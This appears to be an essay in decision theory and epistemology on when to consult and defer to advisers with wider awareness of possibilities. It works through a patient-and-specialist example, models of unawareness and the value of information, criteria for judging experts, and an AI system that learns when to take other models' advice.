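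The specialist names sarcoidosis, gives it a credence of 0.4 and recommends taking a tissue sample. The patient gains more from him than she would from the other two together. His awareness makes his evidence more useful, since the technician might see nothing in the same scan that helped him choose between bronchitis and asthma. She also has to take more on trust, including how the scan bears on the disease and whether the sample is worth the risk. Once he has spoken, she knows as well as he does that sarcoidosis is a possibility, but she still depends on him for how likely it is and what to do about it.

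### Does naming a possibility remove the need to defer?

The student's case suggests a general argument that wider awareness gives the patient a reason to consult someone, but never a reason to defer to them. Once the student has named sarcoidosis, the patient is aware of it too and can judge the possibility for herself. If she still defers to someone about it, this must be because that person has better evidence or better judgment.

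This is right about things she has merely overlooked. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe someone who reasons impeccably about which career to choose but forgets to consider her health. If a friend asks "What about your back?", she doesn't have to take anything on trust, because she knows her back better than he does. If he reminds her that she could ask to work part-time, she can also weigh that option as soon as she hears it.

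The argument fails when hearing the name of a possibility does not give her the concept. Steele and Stefánsson mention the early industrialists, who did not consider a global greenhouse effect because it was beyond the science of their day. If you had told one of them that his chimneys would contribute to it, he could have repeated the phrase, but he could not have said how much his coal mattered or what would count as evidence. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility in a decision only if she could factor it into that decision without further reflection or evidence. By this standard, the industrialist is still unaware after you have told him. He can spend years learning the science or defer to an expert. If he defers, he relies on the expert both to understand the possibility and to judge whether it is real.

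Sarcoidosis falls between these cases. After a half-hour conversation, the patient might be able to weigh waiting against having a tissue sample taken, but she still couldn't read her own scan. How much she needs to defer therefore depends on which decision she faces and how much time there is for explanation.

She also has to defer about the possibilities that the specialist does not name. He may have thought of thirty diseases and mentioned only sarcoidosis because he judged the rest not worth discussing. Even if she questions him until she understands sarcoidosis, she won't know whether he was right to leave out the others. When she accepts his list as long enough, she is relying on his awareness as well as his evidence, even if he is entirely honest. If he named all thirty, she would still be relying on him not to have missed another that mattered. The argument leaves this out because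 it covers only the possibility he has just named.

### Can awareness be reduced to information?

Perhaps the patient's possibility space was too small to begin with. If she suspects that the specialist will think of something new, she can include a catch-all possibility, "the cause is something the specialist will name and I have not thought of". Suppose she gives it a credence of 0.25, which leaves 0.45 for bronchitis and 0.3 for asthma. When he says "sarcoidosis", he tells her what the catch-all stood for, so her space already covered it. If this works, awareness growth is just a way of gaining information, and the standard accounts of deference still apply.

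Steele and Stefánsson argue that a catch-all cannot stand for every possibility a person is unaware of. To understand "everything else", she would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities so that she could subtract those she knows, and there may be no such set. They don't object to vagueness, since a cyclist can give some credence to "an unusual road incident" without thinking of swooping magpies. So they accept what they call a subjective catch-all, which stands only for what a person thinks she may have left out and may later be able to specify. "Whatever the specialist will name" is a catch-all of this kind. It is more definite than most, because the person deferring will be able to tell when the specialist has named something.

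A subjective catch-all explains the choice to consult fairly well. Steele and Stefánsson give a similar example about solar radiation management, a proposed technique for reducing climate change. A policymaker might prefer to use it given each of the consequences she can foresee, and still decide against it overall. She can do this and still maximise expected utility if she gives some credence to consequences she cannot foresee and expects them to be bad enough. That expectation can be reasonable, for example because major new technologies have done unexpected harm in the past.

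The patient may reason in the same way. If she has bronchitis, it will clear up without the specialist, and if she has asthma, she already owns an inhaler. The appointment would be a waste of time if these were the only possibilities in her space. She makes it anyway, which is sensible if she gives 0.25 to something else that the specialist may be able to name and treat, although whether it is worth the price is another question. She can also have a separate catch-all for each adviser, which explains why she goes to the specialist and not back to the technician.

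The explanation applies only to people who suspect that they have missed something. Steele and Stefánsson leave catch-alls out of their general model because many people have no such suspicion. The patient with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 had none. If her sister makes her see the specialist, she will still become aware of sarcoidosis, but she had no catch-all for his answer to fill in.

What the patient should believe afterwards is harder to explain in this way, even if she did have a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle, Awareness Reflection, for people who expect their awareness to grow. If you expect only to become more aware, and not less rational or less informed, then your present credence in any proposition should equal the credence you expect to have in it later. Why, they ask, would you not trust someone who is exactly like you except more aware? The principle has the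 same form as the standard rule, with a more aware future self in the role of the expert:

P(A | my later credence function is P⁺) = P⁺(A).

They support it by showing that a bookmaker could offer someone who violated it a series of bets that would guarantee her an overall loss, even though she would consider each bet fair. The argument assumes that she can already entertain the credences she might later have.

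The patient's credence of 0.25 in the catch-all satisfies the principle if she thinks the specialist's answer is equally likely to move it to 0.45 or to 0.05. But the principle doesn't determine which answers should raise her credence and which should lower it. It also doesn't apply to "I have sarcoidosis", because A has to be a proposition she can already think about. Steele and Stefánsson themselves conclude that no general rule determines a person's credences once her awareness has grown.

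A defender of the reduction could try to do better by using a description. Suppose that before the appointment, the patient has a credence of 0.6 that she has whatever disease the specialist considers most likely. When he says that sarcoidosis is the most likely disease, she can give it a credence of 0.6. She gets this definite number by ordinary reasoning from a proposition that was already in her space.

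But she would not do this for everything he might say. If the specialist blames a curse, the patient should not give the curse 0.6. Elga makes a similar point about weather forecasts. If his forecaster is confident that it will snow tomorrow, he will be too, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she is crazy. The patient's credence has to depend on what the specialist names, and this makes her case different from the raffle. The organiser can decide in advance what he would believe whichever ticket won, but the patient cannot do this for diseases she has never heard of. Even if she accepts 0.6 for sarcoidosis, she faces the same problem as the car owner in Roussos's example, since she still needs credences about her eyes, her workshop and the tissue sample.

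Li (2008) argues in *Information Structures with Unawareness* that a message that reminds someone of a question must be informative, but that this information is "fundamentally different" from information about facts. Her model therefore represents what a person receives as a pair consisting of the questions they are aware of and the facts they have about the answers.

Li illustrates this with Watson, in the same Sherlock Holmes story about the silent dog. Watson knows that the dog did not bark, but it never occurs to him to ask whether there was an intruder. Li's full model has two states, one with an intruder and a barking dog, and one with neither. Watson's factual information rules out the first state, but his possibility space does not contain the question, so he cannot use that information to answer it. If somebody asks him whether there was an intruder, he will see at once that there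 wasn't. Whoever asks him does not need to know the answer, or even that the dog was silent. The patient's sore eyes are a similar case, except that the student also had to tell her a fact about the disease.

In practice, a person who hears a new possibility often also learns facts from it. *Dynamic Awareness* gives an example in which an agent becomes aware of one proposition, without directly learning that anything is true, and thereby implicitly learns that another proposition is true. Suppose the patient knows that her specialist mentions unfamiliar diseases only when a scan looks abnormal. When he mentions sarcoidosis, she can infer that her scan looks abnormal before he says so. This is ordinary information, since she could have had a credence in an abnormal scan beforehand and can revise it by conditionalisation. But conditionalisation alone cannot settle what she should believe about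 sarcoidosis or what it would do to her, because she could not have had a credence about either before he mentioned it.

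## When is it worth consulting someone who is more aware?

The patient has to decide whether to see the specialist before he has told her anything. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that getting free information before choosing never lowers the expected utility of someone who maximises expected utility. The patient may learn something misleading, but she cannot expect in advance to be worse off for having looked.

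Neth illustrates this in *Rational Aversion to Information* with a race between two horses, A and B, which you think are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 if you are right and loses $2 if you are wrong. Each bet has an expected value of −$0.50, so you should not bet. But suppose you can first hear an accurate weather forecast, and you think A has a ¾ chance of winning in the rain and B has a ¾ chance in sunshine. Once you know the weather, you can bet on the horse more likely to win and expect to gain $0.25.

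In general, let p(E) be your credence that you will hear the answer E, and let EU(f | E) be the expected utility of option f given that answer. Good's theorem states that

Σ_E p(E) × max_f EU(f | E) ≥ max_f EU(f).

The right-hand side is the value of choosing now, when you must pick one option for all the answers, and the left-hand side is the value of choosing later, when you can pick the best option for each answer. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* sets out the proof, which relies on the fact that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. If one option is best whatever the answer, the two sides are equal and the information has no value.

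The theorem assumes that the information is free and that getting it doesn't change your options or their outcomes. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, you learn from a plot summary who the villain of a crime novel is, which spoils the book you were going to choose. The theorem also assumes you are certain that you will update by conditionalisation. Neth shows that someone who doubts this can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information.

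The most important assumption here is that the set of possible states is fixed. The answers E divide up possibilities you already recognise, and you choose from the same options before and after hearing an answer. But the patient has no credence that the specialist will say "sarcoidosis", and the treatment he would recommend is not among her options.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025) proves a similar theorem for people whose options are too coarse. In its example, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they notice that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. Before thinking harder about an option, a rational person expects its value to stay the same on average. But she may discover better and worse versions of it, and she can then choose the better one. London and Mohseni conclude that pausing to refine one's options has positive expected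 utility under broad conditions, and they suggest treating entirely new options as refinements of a catch-all option. This gives the patient a reason to expect some benefit from the specialist, but he charges a fee, so she also needs to know how large the benefit is.

### A rule for the patient

Suppose the patient owns an inhaler that relieves bronchitis and asthma equally well. Learning for certain which one she has would not change what she does, so she should not pay for a test to find out.

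Now suppose she has a credence of q that her cough has a cause she cannot name. If it does, the specialist's advice leaves her better off by g on average, compared with carrying on with the inhaler. This average allows for the chance that he doesn't find the cause. The appointment costs c in money and time, whatever she has. We can then state a rule for conditional consultation. She sees the specialist if

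qg > c,

and she follows his advice if he names something new. Otherwise she goes on using the inhaler. If she were going to ignore his advice, g would be zero and she should stay at home.

Let q = 0.1, g = 50 and c = 3, with g and c in the same units of utility. The expected gain is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which exceeds c by 2, so she should go. All of this gain comes from the possibility she cannot name. The break-even value of q is 3/50, or 0.06.

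But she may have no good reason to pick 0.1. If the most she can say is that q lies somewhere between 0.02 and 0.2, the rule no longer gives her an answer:

| q | Expected gain (qg) | Gain minus cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | −2 | Stay at home |
| 0.06 | 3 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | Consult |
| 0.2 | 10 | 7 | Consult |

She would go if she chose the midpoint, 0.11, and stay at home if she chose 0.05, but she has no more reason to choose 0.11 than 0.05.

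Sometimes she can decide with only a rough idea of q. A phone call that cost her only 0.5 would be worth making at every value of q in the table. The full appointment would also be worthwhile at every value if g were above 150, perhaps because an untreated disease could destroy her sight. If g were below 15, she should stay at home at every value.

The rule also leaves out the harm that advice can do. Suppose that if she has bronchitis or asthma, the specialist sometimes orders a tissue sample she doesn't need, and the average harm to her is h. She should then go only if qg − (1 − q)h > c. With h = 3 and the original numbers, the left-hand side is 5 − 2.7 = 2.3, which is less than c = 3, so she should stay at home even if she is sure that q is 0.1.

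### Where could the numbers come from?

Even without naming a disease, the patient can find out how often people like her turn out to have one they had not thought of. Suppose her family doctor has referred 50 patients with similar coughs, and five of them came back with a diagnosis that neither he nor they had considered. That suggests a q of 0.1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.21, which includes the break-even value of 0.06. If a hospital found 50 such cases among 500 patients, the interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.13, entirely above the break-even value, so she should go. Records could also help her estimate g by showing how much better those patients did than similar patients who stayed at home.

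Her own past is a less reliable guide, even though past surprises are a reason to expect more of them. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, imagine a tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They have never missed a day, so they have never seen evidence against the belief. Similarly, if the patient uses her inhaler for every cough and most coughs clear up by themselves, she will rarely discover that she has missed something. Her estimate of q may then be too low because she has never consulted anyone.

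Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, proposes estimating unawareness in the way that chess engines decide when to stop searching. Let v be your current estimate of how much better one action is than another. As you think of more considerations, v changes. West assumes that you cannot predict in which direction it will move, because if you could, you should have moved it already. Let R be the total squared movement you still expect. By a standard result called Cantelli's inequality, the probability that unlimited further thought would reverse your verdict is at most

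1 / (1 + v²/R).

If v is 2, this is 0.2 when R is 1 and 0.5 when R is 4. West suggests estimating R from how much your estimate has moved so far, on the assumption that people tend to think of the most important considerations first. West means important in your own judgment, so a consideration you think of last may actually matter most.

The chess engine Stockfish uses a related test. It decides whether to keep searching based partly on how often its preferred move has changed. In West's illustration, the engine switches to another move on its 16th round of search and switches back on the 18th. It stops on the 20th, after its preferred move has stayed the same for three rounds.

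Pedro Afonso, commenting on the essay, objected that engines judge positions well because they have been trained on many games, whereas the future may not resemble anything we have seen. West replied that Cantelli's inequality holds regardless, but accepted that the estimate of R depends on the future resembling what we have seen. So the formula turns the difficulty of finding q into the difficulty of finding R.

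A further problem is that West's model describes someone who already has the relevant facts but hasn't had time to combine them. This fits the person who forgot about her back when choosing a career, but not the patient, who could think about her cough until her estimate stopped changing and still never have heard of sarcoidosis. A settled estimate would give her a reason to stop thinking about it on her own, but not to avoid the specialist. To judge how much he might change her mind, she should look at how much other specialists have changed it in the past.

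### Asking again, and hearing without asking

If the specialist finds nothing, whether she should pay for a second opinion depends on how likely he was to find an unnamed cause if there was one. Suppose that chance was one half and finding the cause is worth 100, so that g is 50 as before. His failure should then lower her credence in such a cause from 0.1 to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. A second specialist with the same chance of finding a cause the first had missed would bring an expected gain of about 2.6. That is less than the cost of 3, so a second appointment is not worth it, though the first was.

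*MDPs with Unawareness* (2014) treats repeated search more generally. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of someone who makes a series of choices with uncertain effects. Here she is also unaware of some of her available actions, and can discover them only by choosing a special action, "explore". *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) explains that whether she can learn to act nearly as well as possible, and how long it takes, depends on D(1,t). This is the probability that the t-th attempt succeeds if one useful action is left to find and every earlier attempt has failed. If it is too low, nobody can learn to act nearly as well as possible. If it is somewhat higher, she can learn but may need exponentially long, and if it is high enough, she can learn in a reasonable time.

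Someone who keeps searching can still fail, even if every attempt has some chance of success. If the chance is always 0.1, she will almost certainly succeed eventually. But if it falls from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, the probability that she never succeeds is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals one half. Similarly, if the patient's later advisers all trained at the same hospital as the first, seeing more of them may add very little.

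None of these rules helps someone who doesn't suspect that she is missing anything. Her q is zero, so she never asks. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, solve this by letting the expert speak first. They give the example of a senior pharmacologist who objects to a prescription because the patient carries a newly discovered genetic trait, which the prescriber had not foreseen. In their model, the expert interrupts a learner only when all of these conditions hold:

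- Enough time has passed since the last piece of advice.
- The learner is doing much worse than it could, or is taking too long to finish.
- A better action was available.

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) presents a similar model. In its farming example, the expert remarks that it would have been better to apply pesticide than fertiliser, and the learner discovers from this that applying pesticide is an option. Innes and Lascarides guarantee that their learner eventually acts nearly as well as possible, however little it was aware of at first, but they assume that the expert knows the whole problem, cooperates and never makes mistakes. The patient would also need an expert who was already watching her, which is one reason to have regular check-ups even when nothing seems wrong.

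### Paying for awareness and paying for information

A specialist offers both awareness and information, and it helps to know which the patient is paying for. In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2013) defines a value for each and proves that the two values add up to a constant.

Quiggin's two-state case fits a farmer who may face a wet year or a dry year, with equal probability. Let y* be the most she can earn in one kind of year if she prepares only for that kind, in which case she earns nothing in the other. Let ȳ be the most she can earn in both kinds of year if she prepares equally for both. She can be in three situations:

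- If she is aware only of wet years, she prepares only for those and earns y* half the time. Her expected income is y*/2.
- If she is aware of both but doesn't know which is coming, she prepares for both and earns ȳ.
- If she is aware of both and knows which is coming, she prepares for that one and earns y*.

The value of awareness is the gain from the first situation to the second, ȳ − y*/2. The value of information is the gain from the second to the third, y* − ȳ. They add up to y*/2, whatever ȳ is. If y* is 2, the sum is 1, and ȳ determines how it divides:

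| How preparing for one year affects the other | ȳ | Value of awareness | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit of income gained in one is lost in the other | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An intermediate case (the squares of the two incomes add up to 4) | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Preparing for one takes almost nothing from the other | almost 2 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

With more than two states, the sum is Σ π_s(1 − π_s)y*_s, where π_s is both the probability of state s and the probability that the person is aware only of state s. The published version, Quiggin (2016), adds that the sum does not depend on the available choices "except for scale effects", which here means that the sum grows with y*.

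The result is less surprising than it may sound, because the sum covers the whole move from knowing of one state to knowing which state is true, and ȳ only marks a point along the way. The result also compares different decision problems, so it does not imply that someone who has just become more aware will find information less valuable.

What is worth paying for depends on the treatments available to the patient. If one harmless drug treated bronchitis, asthma and sarcoidosis, she would get almost all the benefit of a consultation from learning that sarcoidosis exists, which the medical student could tell her for free. If each disease needed its own treatment and she could choose only one, a longer list of possible diseases would help her little without a diagnosis.

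The division depends on how we model unawareness. The farmer who has never thought of dry years leaves herself with nothing in a dry year. Quiggin also describes someone who doesn't distinguish the two kinds of year and considers only plans that earn the same in both. This second person already chooses ȳ, so becoming aware of the distinction is worth nothing to her by itself.

Information never does harm in Quiggin's model, but Galanis (2015) proves in *The value of information under unawareness* that it can. The person in Galanis's model has correct probabilities for everything he is aware of, and he understands his options and their payoffs. He makes mistakes because what he is aware of varies with what is true, and he misreads what this variation reveals.

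An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a patient knows that she has form A, B or C of a disease, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A drug would make her better off by 10 if she has B and worse off by 10 if she has A or C. Its expected value is 4 − 6 = −2, so she refuses it and gets 0. A laboratory then offers her a free report. If she has A, the report rules out C, and if she has C, it rules out A. If she has B, it states that her blood contains a protein found only in people with B. She has never heard of this protein.

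If she has B, she learns about the protein, takes the drug and gains 10. If she has A, she learns only that she does not have C. Someone who knew about the protein would notice that the report doesn't mention it and conclude that she has A. This patient can't notice the omission, so her credence in B rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. She takes the drug and loses 10, and the same happens if she has C. On average she gets 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, compared with 0 without the report. A reader who knew about the protein would take the drug only when she had B, and gain 4 on average.

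Quiggin and Galanis reach different results because they assume that information arrives at different times. Quiggin's farmer becomes fully aware first, and then learns exactly which state is true. In Galanis's model, information reaches someone who is still unaware, and only some messages make him more aware. If a doctor had told this patient about the protein before she opened the report, the report would have been worth 4 to her. She might therefore do better to pay someone to read it with her than to read it alone for free. If she suspects she would misread it and can't find help, she may be right not to open it. Neth's argument allows for this, because she is not certain that she will update correctly.

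### Fear and hope about the unknown

The unknown can be a consequence of the treatment as well as a disease that a specialist might treat. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) consider a choice between two drugs for the same condition. People have taken the older one for years without side effects. The newer one did better in trials, but may have long-term effects that nobody can yet describe. Karni and Vierø write x for "none of the consequences I know of", and give it a probability and a utility.

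Suppose success has a utility of 100 and failure 0. The older drug works with probability 0.6, so its expected utility is 60. The newer drug works with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2 and leads to x with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 70 + 0.1u(x), so the patient should take it only if u(x) is above −100. A patient who dreads the unknown might give x a utility of −150 and choose the older drug. Someone who finds the unknown exciting could give x a higher utility than success.

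Karni and Vierø use a person's choices to infer the utility she gives to something that nobody can describe and that may not exist. They allow only bets that somebody could settle, so she can bet on receiving "whatever new consequence turns up" only in states where one does turn up. They also describe behaviour that would show that she takes x into account. For example, she might bet that the newer drug is more likely to succeed, and still take the older one.

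The theory helps explain why the same advice can be worth more to one patient than to another. Suppose an adviser could tell a patient beforehand whether the newer drug would have an unforeseen effect on her. She would then take the older drug if it would, and the newer one otherwise. Assuming that the older drug's chance of success is the same either way, her expected utility would be 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 76. The patient with a u(x) of −150, who would otherwise take the older drug and get 60, gains 16 from the advice. A patient who thinks x no worse than failure, and would otherwise take the newer drug and get 70, gains only 6.

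Karni and Vierø also allow the probability of x to fall, rise or stay the same when someone discovers a new consequence. Exploring the Earth left fewer regions to discover, whereas the discovery of atoms suggested there was much more to find. After hearing about sarcoidosis, the patient with the cough might think her list is now complete, or that there must be dozens of other diseases she has never heard of. In the second case, she has more reason to seek another opinion than if she had learned nothing from the appointment.

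She can't use the theory to judge whether her fear or hope is justified, because any u(x) that fits a consistent pattern of choices is compatible with it. It also covers only unknown consequences, because Karni and Vierø leave the discovery of new actions to future work. So it can represent her worry about a drug's side effects, but not her hope that the specialist knows of a treatment she has never heard of. Karni and Vierø contrast their theory with one by Grant and Quiggin, in which any act that might bring an unfavourable surprise ranks below every act free of surprises. On that view, no success rate could justify taking a drug that might have unforeseen bad effects.

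### Leaving the decision open

Someone who expects to learn more usually wants to put off her decision, whether she is uncertain or suspects she is unaware of something. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, finds a way to tell these two reasons apart. Hal wants a new phone in six months, and his mother will buy it for him, but he has to give her instructions today. If he is only uncertain about prices and features, he can write a contingent plan, which names a phone for each thing he might learn. But if he suspects there will be a phone he has never heard of, he can't name it in any plan.

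Piermont calls a plan acceptable if Hal knows today that, when the time comes, the phone it prescribes will be available and he will not know of a better one. If there are finitely many states and he is aware of everything, at least one plan is acceptable, however uncertain he is. If he finds every plan unacceptable, he must know that there may be something he is unaware of. Uncertainty alone cannot explain his refusal, because he could have made the plan depend on everything he was uncertain about.

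Piermont also describes how to measure the strength of this reluctance. An experimenter asks Hal for his best plan and the smallest payment he would accept to commit to it, then draws an amount of money at random. If the amount is at least as large as the payment Hal named, he receives that amount and must follow the plan. Otherwise he chooses later. Hal gains nothing by misstating the smallest payment he would accept, and if he is fully aware, that payment is zero.

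In practice, people have other reasons for refusing to commit. A complete plan may be too long to write, and Piermont notes that a court may be unable to check whether the conditions in a contract hold. The price is also hard to interpret. If Hal asks for 5, he may think there is a 0.1 chance of a phone that is better by 50, or a 0.01 chance of one that is better by 500.

The patient faces a similar choice if the specialist is going to examine her lungs while she is sedated. She could sign a form that tells him what to do in each case, for example to take a sample if he sees inflammation and to stop if he doesn't. The form is enough if she is unsure only about which of these he will see. If she suspects that he may find something she has never heard of, she has reason to let him decide on the spot. With q = 0.1 and g = 50, she would lose 5 on average by binding him to the form, provided that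 he is competent and honest enough to use the freedom well. A patient who had never suspected that her list was incomplete would sign the form without hesitation, even though she might lose more by it.

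## How can someone judge an adviser whose reasons she cannot follow?

A patient who lets the specialist decide while she is sedated relies on his competence, and so far she has simply assumed it. She cannot check his reasoning, because she cannot read her own scan. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson in this position could still have good grounds for trusting one adviser over another. In his version of the problem, two people who both claim to be experts contradict each other, and a novice has to choose between them without becoming an expert herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

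- the arguments the advisers give, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- their credentials, and what other experts think of them
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell whether it is true. She may understand the statement but be unable to check it, as when a doctor says her lungs are inflamed, or she may not understand it at all. Claims to wider awareness are often of this more difficult kind.

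### Real and invented possibilities

Suppose one doctor tells a patient that she may have sarcoidosis, and another tells her that she may have "pulmonary velosis", a disease he has made up. She has heard of neither. If the second doctor had said "bronchitis", she could have compared his claim with what she knows about bronchitis, but she knows nothing about velosis. She also can't count it against velosis that she had never thought of it, since she had never thought of sarcoidosis either.

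An adviser who invents possibilities can also do well in an argument. Goldman suggests that if one adviser rebuts every point and the other cannot, a novice may infer that the first knows more, even if she can't judge the rebuttals. But an adviser can answer almost any point with "you haven't considered velosis". Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that well-prepared debaters will outshine real experts in any case, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

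Agreement from other experts is more useful if they reached their opinions separately. Goldman shows with Bayes' theorem that a second adviser's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the patient shows her scan to a second doctor without mentioning sarcoidosis. If the disease exists, he might name it with probability 0.2. If the first doctor made it up, the probability that the second names it too might be 0.001. If he does name it, the odds that the disease exists are multiplied by 200. But if she tells him what the first doctor said, and he would go along with a colleague 70% of the time whether or not the disease exists, his agreement adds no evidence. A medical dictionary would settle this particular question, though it may not list an unusual risk of an operation.

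Levy doubts that novices can judge whether experts are independent enough. Scientists rely on one another's work, and how much reliance is appropriate varies from field to field, so an outsider would need expertise to recognise when it is excessive. He concludes that criteria like Goldman's can only extend trust from sources a person already trusts to new ones, so they help only if she already trusts the right people.

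This seems too pessimistic about the patient's case, because she can make the two opinions more independent by not telling the second doctor what the first one said. But she can't change the training the doctors share, and if both learned from the same textbooks, they may both overlook the same disease. Their separate agreement is therefore good evidence that sarcoidosis is a real disease, but much weaker evidence that they have considered every possibility.

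Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge a statement when it is made may be able to check it later. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Likewise, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can see that it works again. Goldman adds that lucky guesses are unlikely when a question has very many possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient. Repeated success is also evidence of awareness, because a doctor who keeps picking the right medicine must have had it in mind.

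### Learning whom to consult from results

People may not need to keep explicit track records. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, simulate a community whose members learn whom to consult by a simple habit. Their data come from 376 people in the United States, who judged how probable each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was. Half the claims were true. Each simulated agent copies one person's answers and has an urn, which at first contains one ball for every agent, including itself. In every round, each agent does the following:

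1. It picks a claim at random and draws a ball from an urn to decide whom to consult.
2. It learns whether the claim is true, and compares the two answers by their Brier scores, the squared distance between a probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false).
3. If the other agent's answer was better, it adds a ball with that agent's name to its own urn. Otherwise it adds a ball with its own name.

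For example, one false claim is that Mexico was the main trading partner of the US in the 1990s. An agent that gave this claim a probability of 0.7 scores 0.49, and one that gave it 0.2 scores 0.04. Lower scores are better, so the first agent would add a ball for the second.

Agents draw only from their own urns in one variant, and in the other from a pool of everybody's balls, which works like a shared reputation. After 1,000 rounds of a typical run with private urns, how often others consulted an agent had a correlation of about 0.81 with the number of claims it classified correctly, and about −0.53 with its average Brier score, where lower is better. Douven and Kriegeskorte then ran each variant 1,000 times and found that the community identified its best members faster and more accurately with pooling.

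Douven and Kriegeskorte also report that agents did better by consulting than they would have done alone. But in each round their program records whichever of the two answers was closer to the truth, so this comparison can never show a loss. Someone who had to choose between the answers before learning the truth would usually gain less and could do worse than on her own. The evidence that agents come to consult the better performers does not depend on this comparison. Douven and Kriegeskorte present their model as a description of how trust can arise and leave open when such trust is justified.

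### An AI agent's rule for consulting

Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, give an AI system an explicit rule for when to take advice. A central language model can answer a question alone or read the answers of six other models first. A memory estimates how likely each of them, including the central model, is to be right about this kind of question, based on earlier questions with verified answers. The rule uses four quantities:

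- κ is the estimated chance that the central model is right on its own.
- T is the estimated reliability of the most reliable adviser on this question.
- ρ is the central model's accuracy after consulting when the advice is trustworthy.
- δ is how much accuracy it loses by consulting when the advice is unreliable.

The estimated accuracy of consulting is

A(T) = Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ).

This equals ρ when T is 1 and κ − δ when T is 0, as it should. Subtracting κ gives the gain from consulting:

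A(T) − κ = T(ρ − κ) − (1 − T)δ.

This has the same form as the patient's rule for seeing a specialist who might also do harm, with the fee set to zero. If good advice helps (ρ > κ) and bad advice hurts (δ > 0), the gain is zero at

T* = δ / (ρ + δ − κ),

and the model should consult whenever T is at least T*. Suppose κ = 0.6, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.2. Then T* = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. An adviser with a reliability of 0.7 would raise the model's accuracy to 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, whereas one with a reliability of 0.3 would lower it to 0.55. If the model were better on its own, with κ = 0.8, the threshold would rise to about 0.67.

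The formula is an approximation, because T is not the probability that good advice is available. If six advisers were each independently right half the time, T would be 0.5, but the chance that at least one was right would be about 0.98. The system partly corrects for this by estimating ρ and δ from the results of consulting at different values of T.

Feng and colleagues tested the system by replacing some of the advisers' answers with wrong ones that were fluent and on topic. With the small language model Qwen3-14B in the central role, the results on their harder set of tasks were:

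| Misleading answers | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when always shown the advice | Accuracy with BaRe-Mem | How often BaRe-Mem consults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

The system learned to stop asking for advice when the advice was bad, even though the bad advice read well. Verified answers to about 170 questions, 1% of the total, were enough for a clear improvement.

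### Answering questions and raising them

Both approaches reward advisers for accurate answers to questions that someone else chose. Goldman's definition of expertise has a similar limit, because it requires the ability to answer new questions "that may be posed" in a field but doesn't mention posing them.

Suppose a technician and a specialist have each seen the same 100 patients with coughs. Ninety had bronchitis or asthma, and the other ten had a condition that neither they nor their family doctors had ever thought of.

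| | Technician | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Right about the other 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Right in total | 81 | 78 |

If the only question is whether a patient has bronchitis or asthma, the record covers just the 90 patients who have one or the other, and the technician looks better. He is still slightly ahead if the question is what is causing each patient's illness. But if missing one of the unexpected diseases does five times as much harm as confusing bronchitis with asthma, his mistakes do 59 units of harm (9 + 5 × 10) and the specialist's do 38 (18 + 5 × 4).

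Open questions are therefore a better test of awareness than questions with listed answers, especially if the scoring reflects what is at stake, but they still depend on someone knowing what to ask. If the patient asks only about her cough, the specialist gets no credit for thinking to ask about her eyes.

A better test would be to record which warnings and options an adviser raised without being asked, and how many of them others later confirmed. The patient can't judge "this may be sarcoidosis" when she hears it, but she can after a pathologist independent of the specialist has examined a tissue sample. The record should also show that the adviser raised the possibility before anyone else on the case did. Options are often easier to check than warnings, because a patient can see whether a treatment she had never heard of helps her.

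Such a record must also include suggestions that were not confirmed. Suppose one adviser raised 10 new possibilities across 100 patients, 6 of them correct, while another raised 3,000, 8 of them correct. The second found slightly more, but his patients had to follow up 375 suggestions for each correct one, compared with fewer than two for the first adviser's patients. An adviser who makes things up would have many suggestions on record, but few would be confirmed.

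Even a careful record can't include diseases that nobody ever discovered, so it may make every adviser's knowledge look more complete than it is. A successful warning may also be hard to confirm. If a doctor tells a woodworker to wear a mask and she stays healthy, her case alone doesn't show whether the danger was real. Comparing many people who followed the warning with similar people who ignored it would help.

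### Advice that goes beyond the learner's vocabulary

Innes and Lascarides show how a learner can benefit from an expert's wider awareness without hearing her reasons. Their learner is a program that starts out unaware of some actions and some of the variables that describe its situation. The expert interrupts only when the learner has just passed over a better action and is doing badly. By default, doing badly means falling more than 0.1 short of the best achievable reward or spending more than 50 steps on one attempt.

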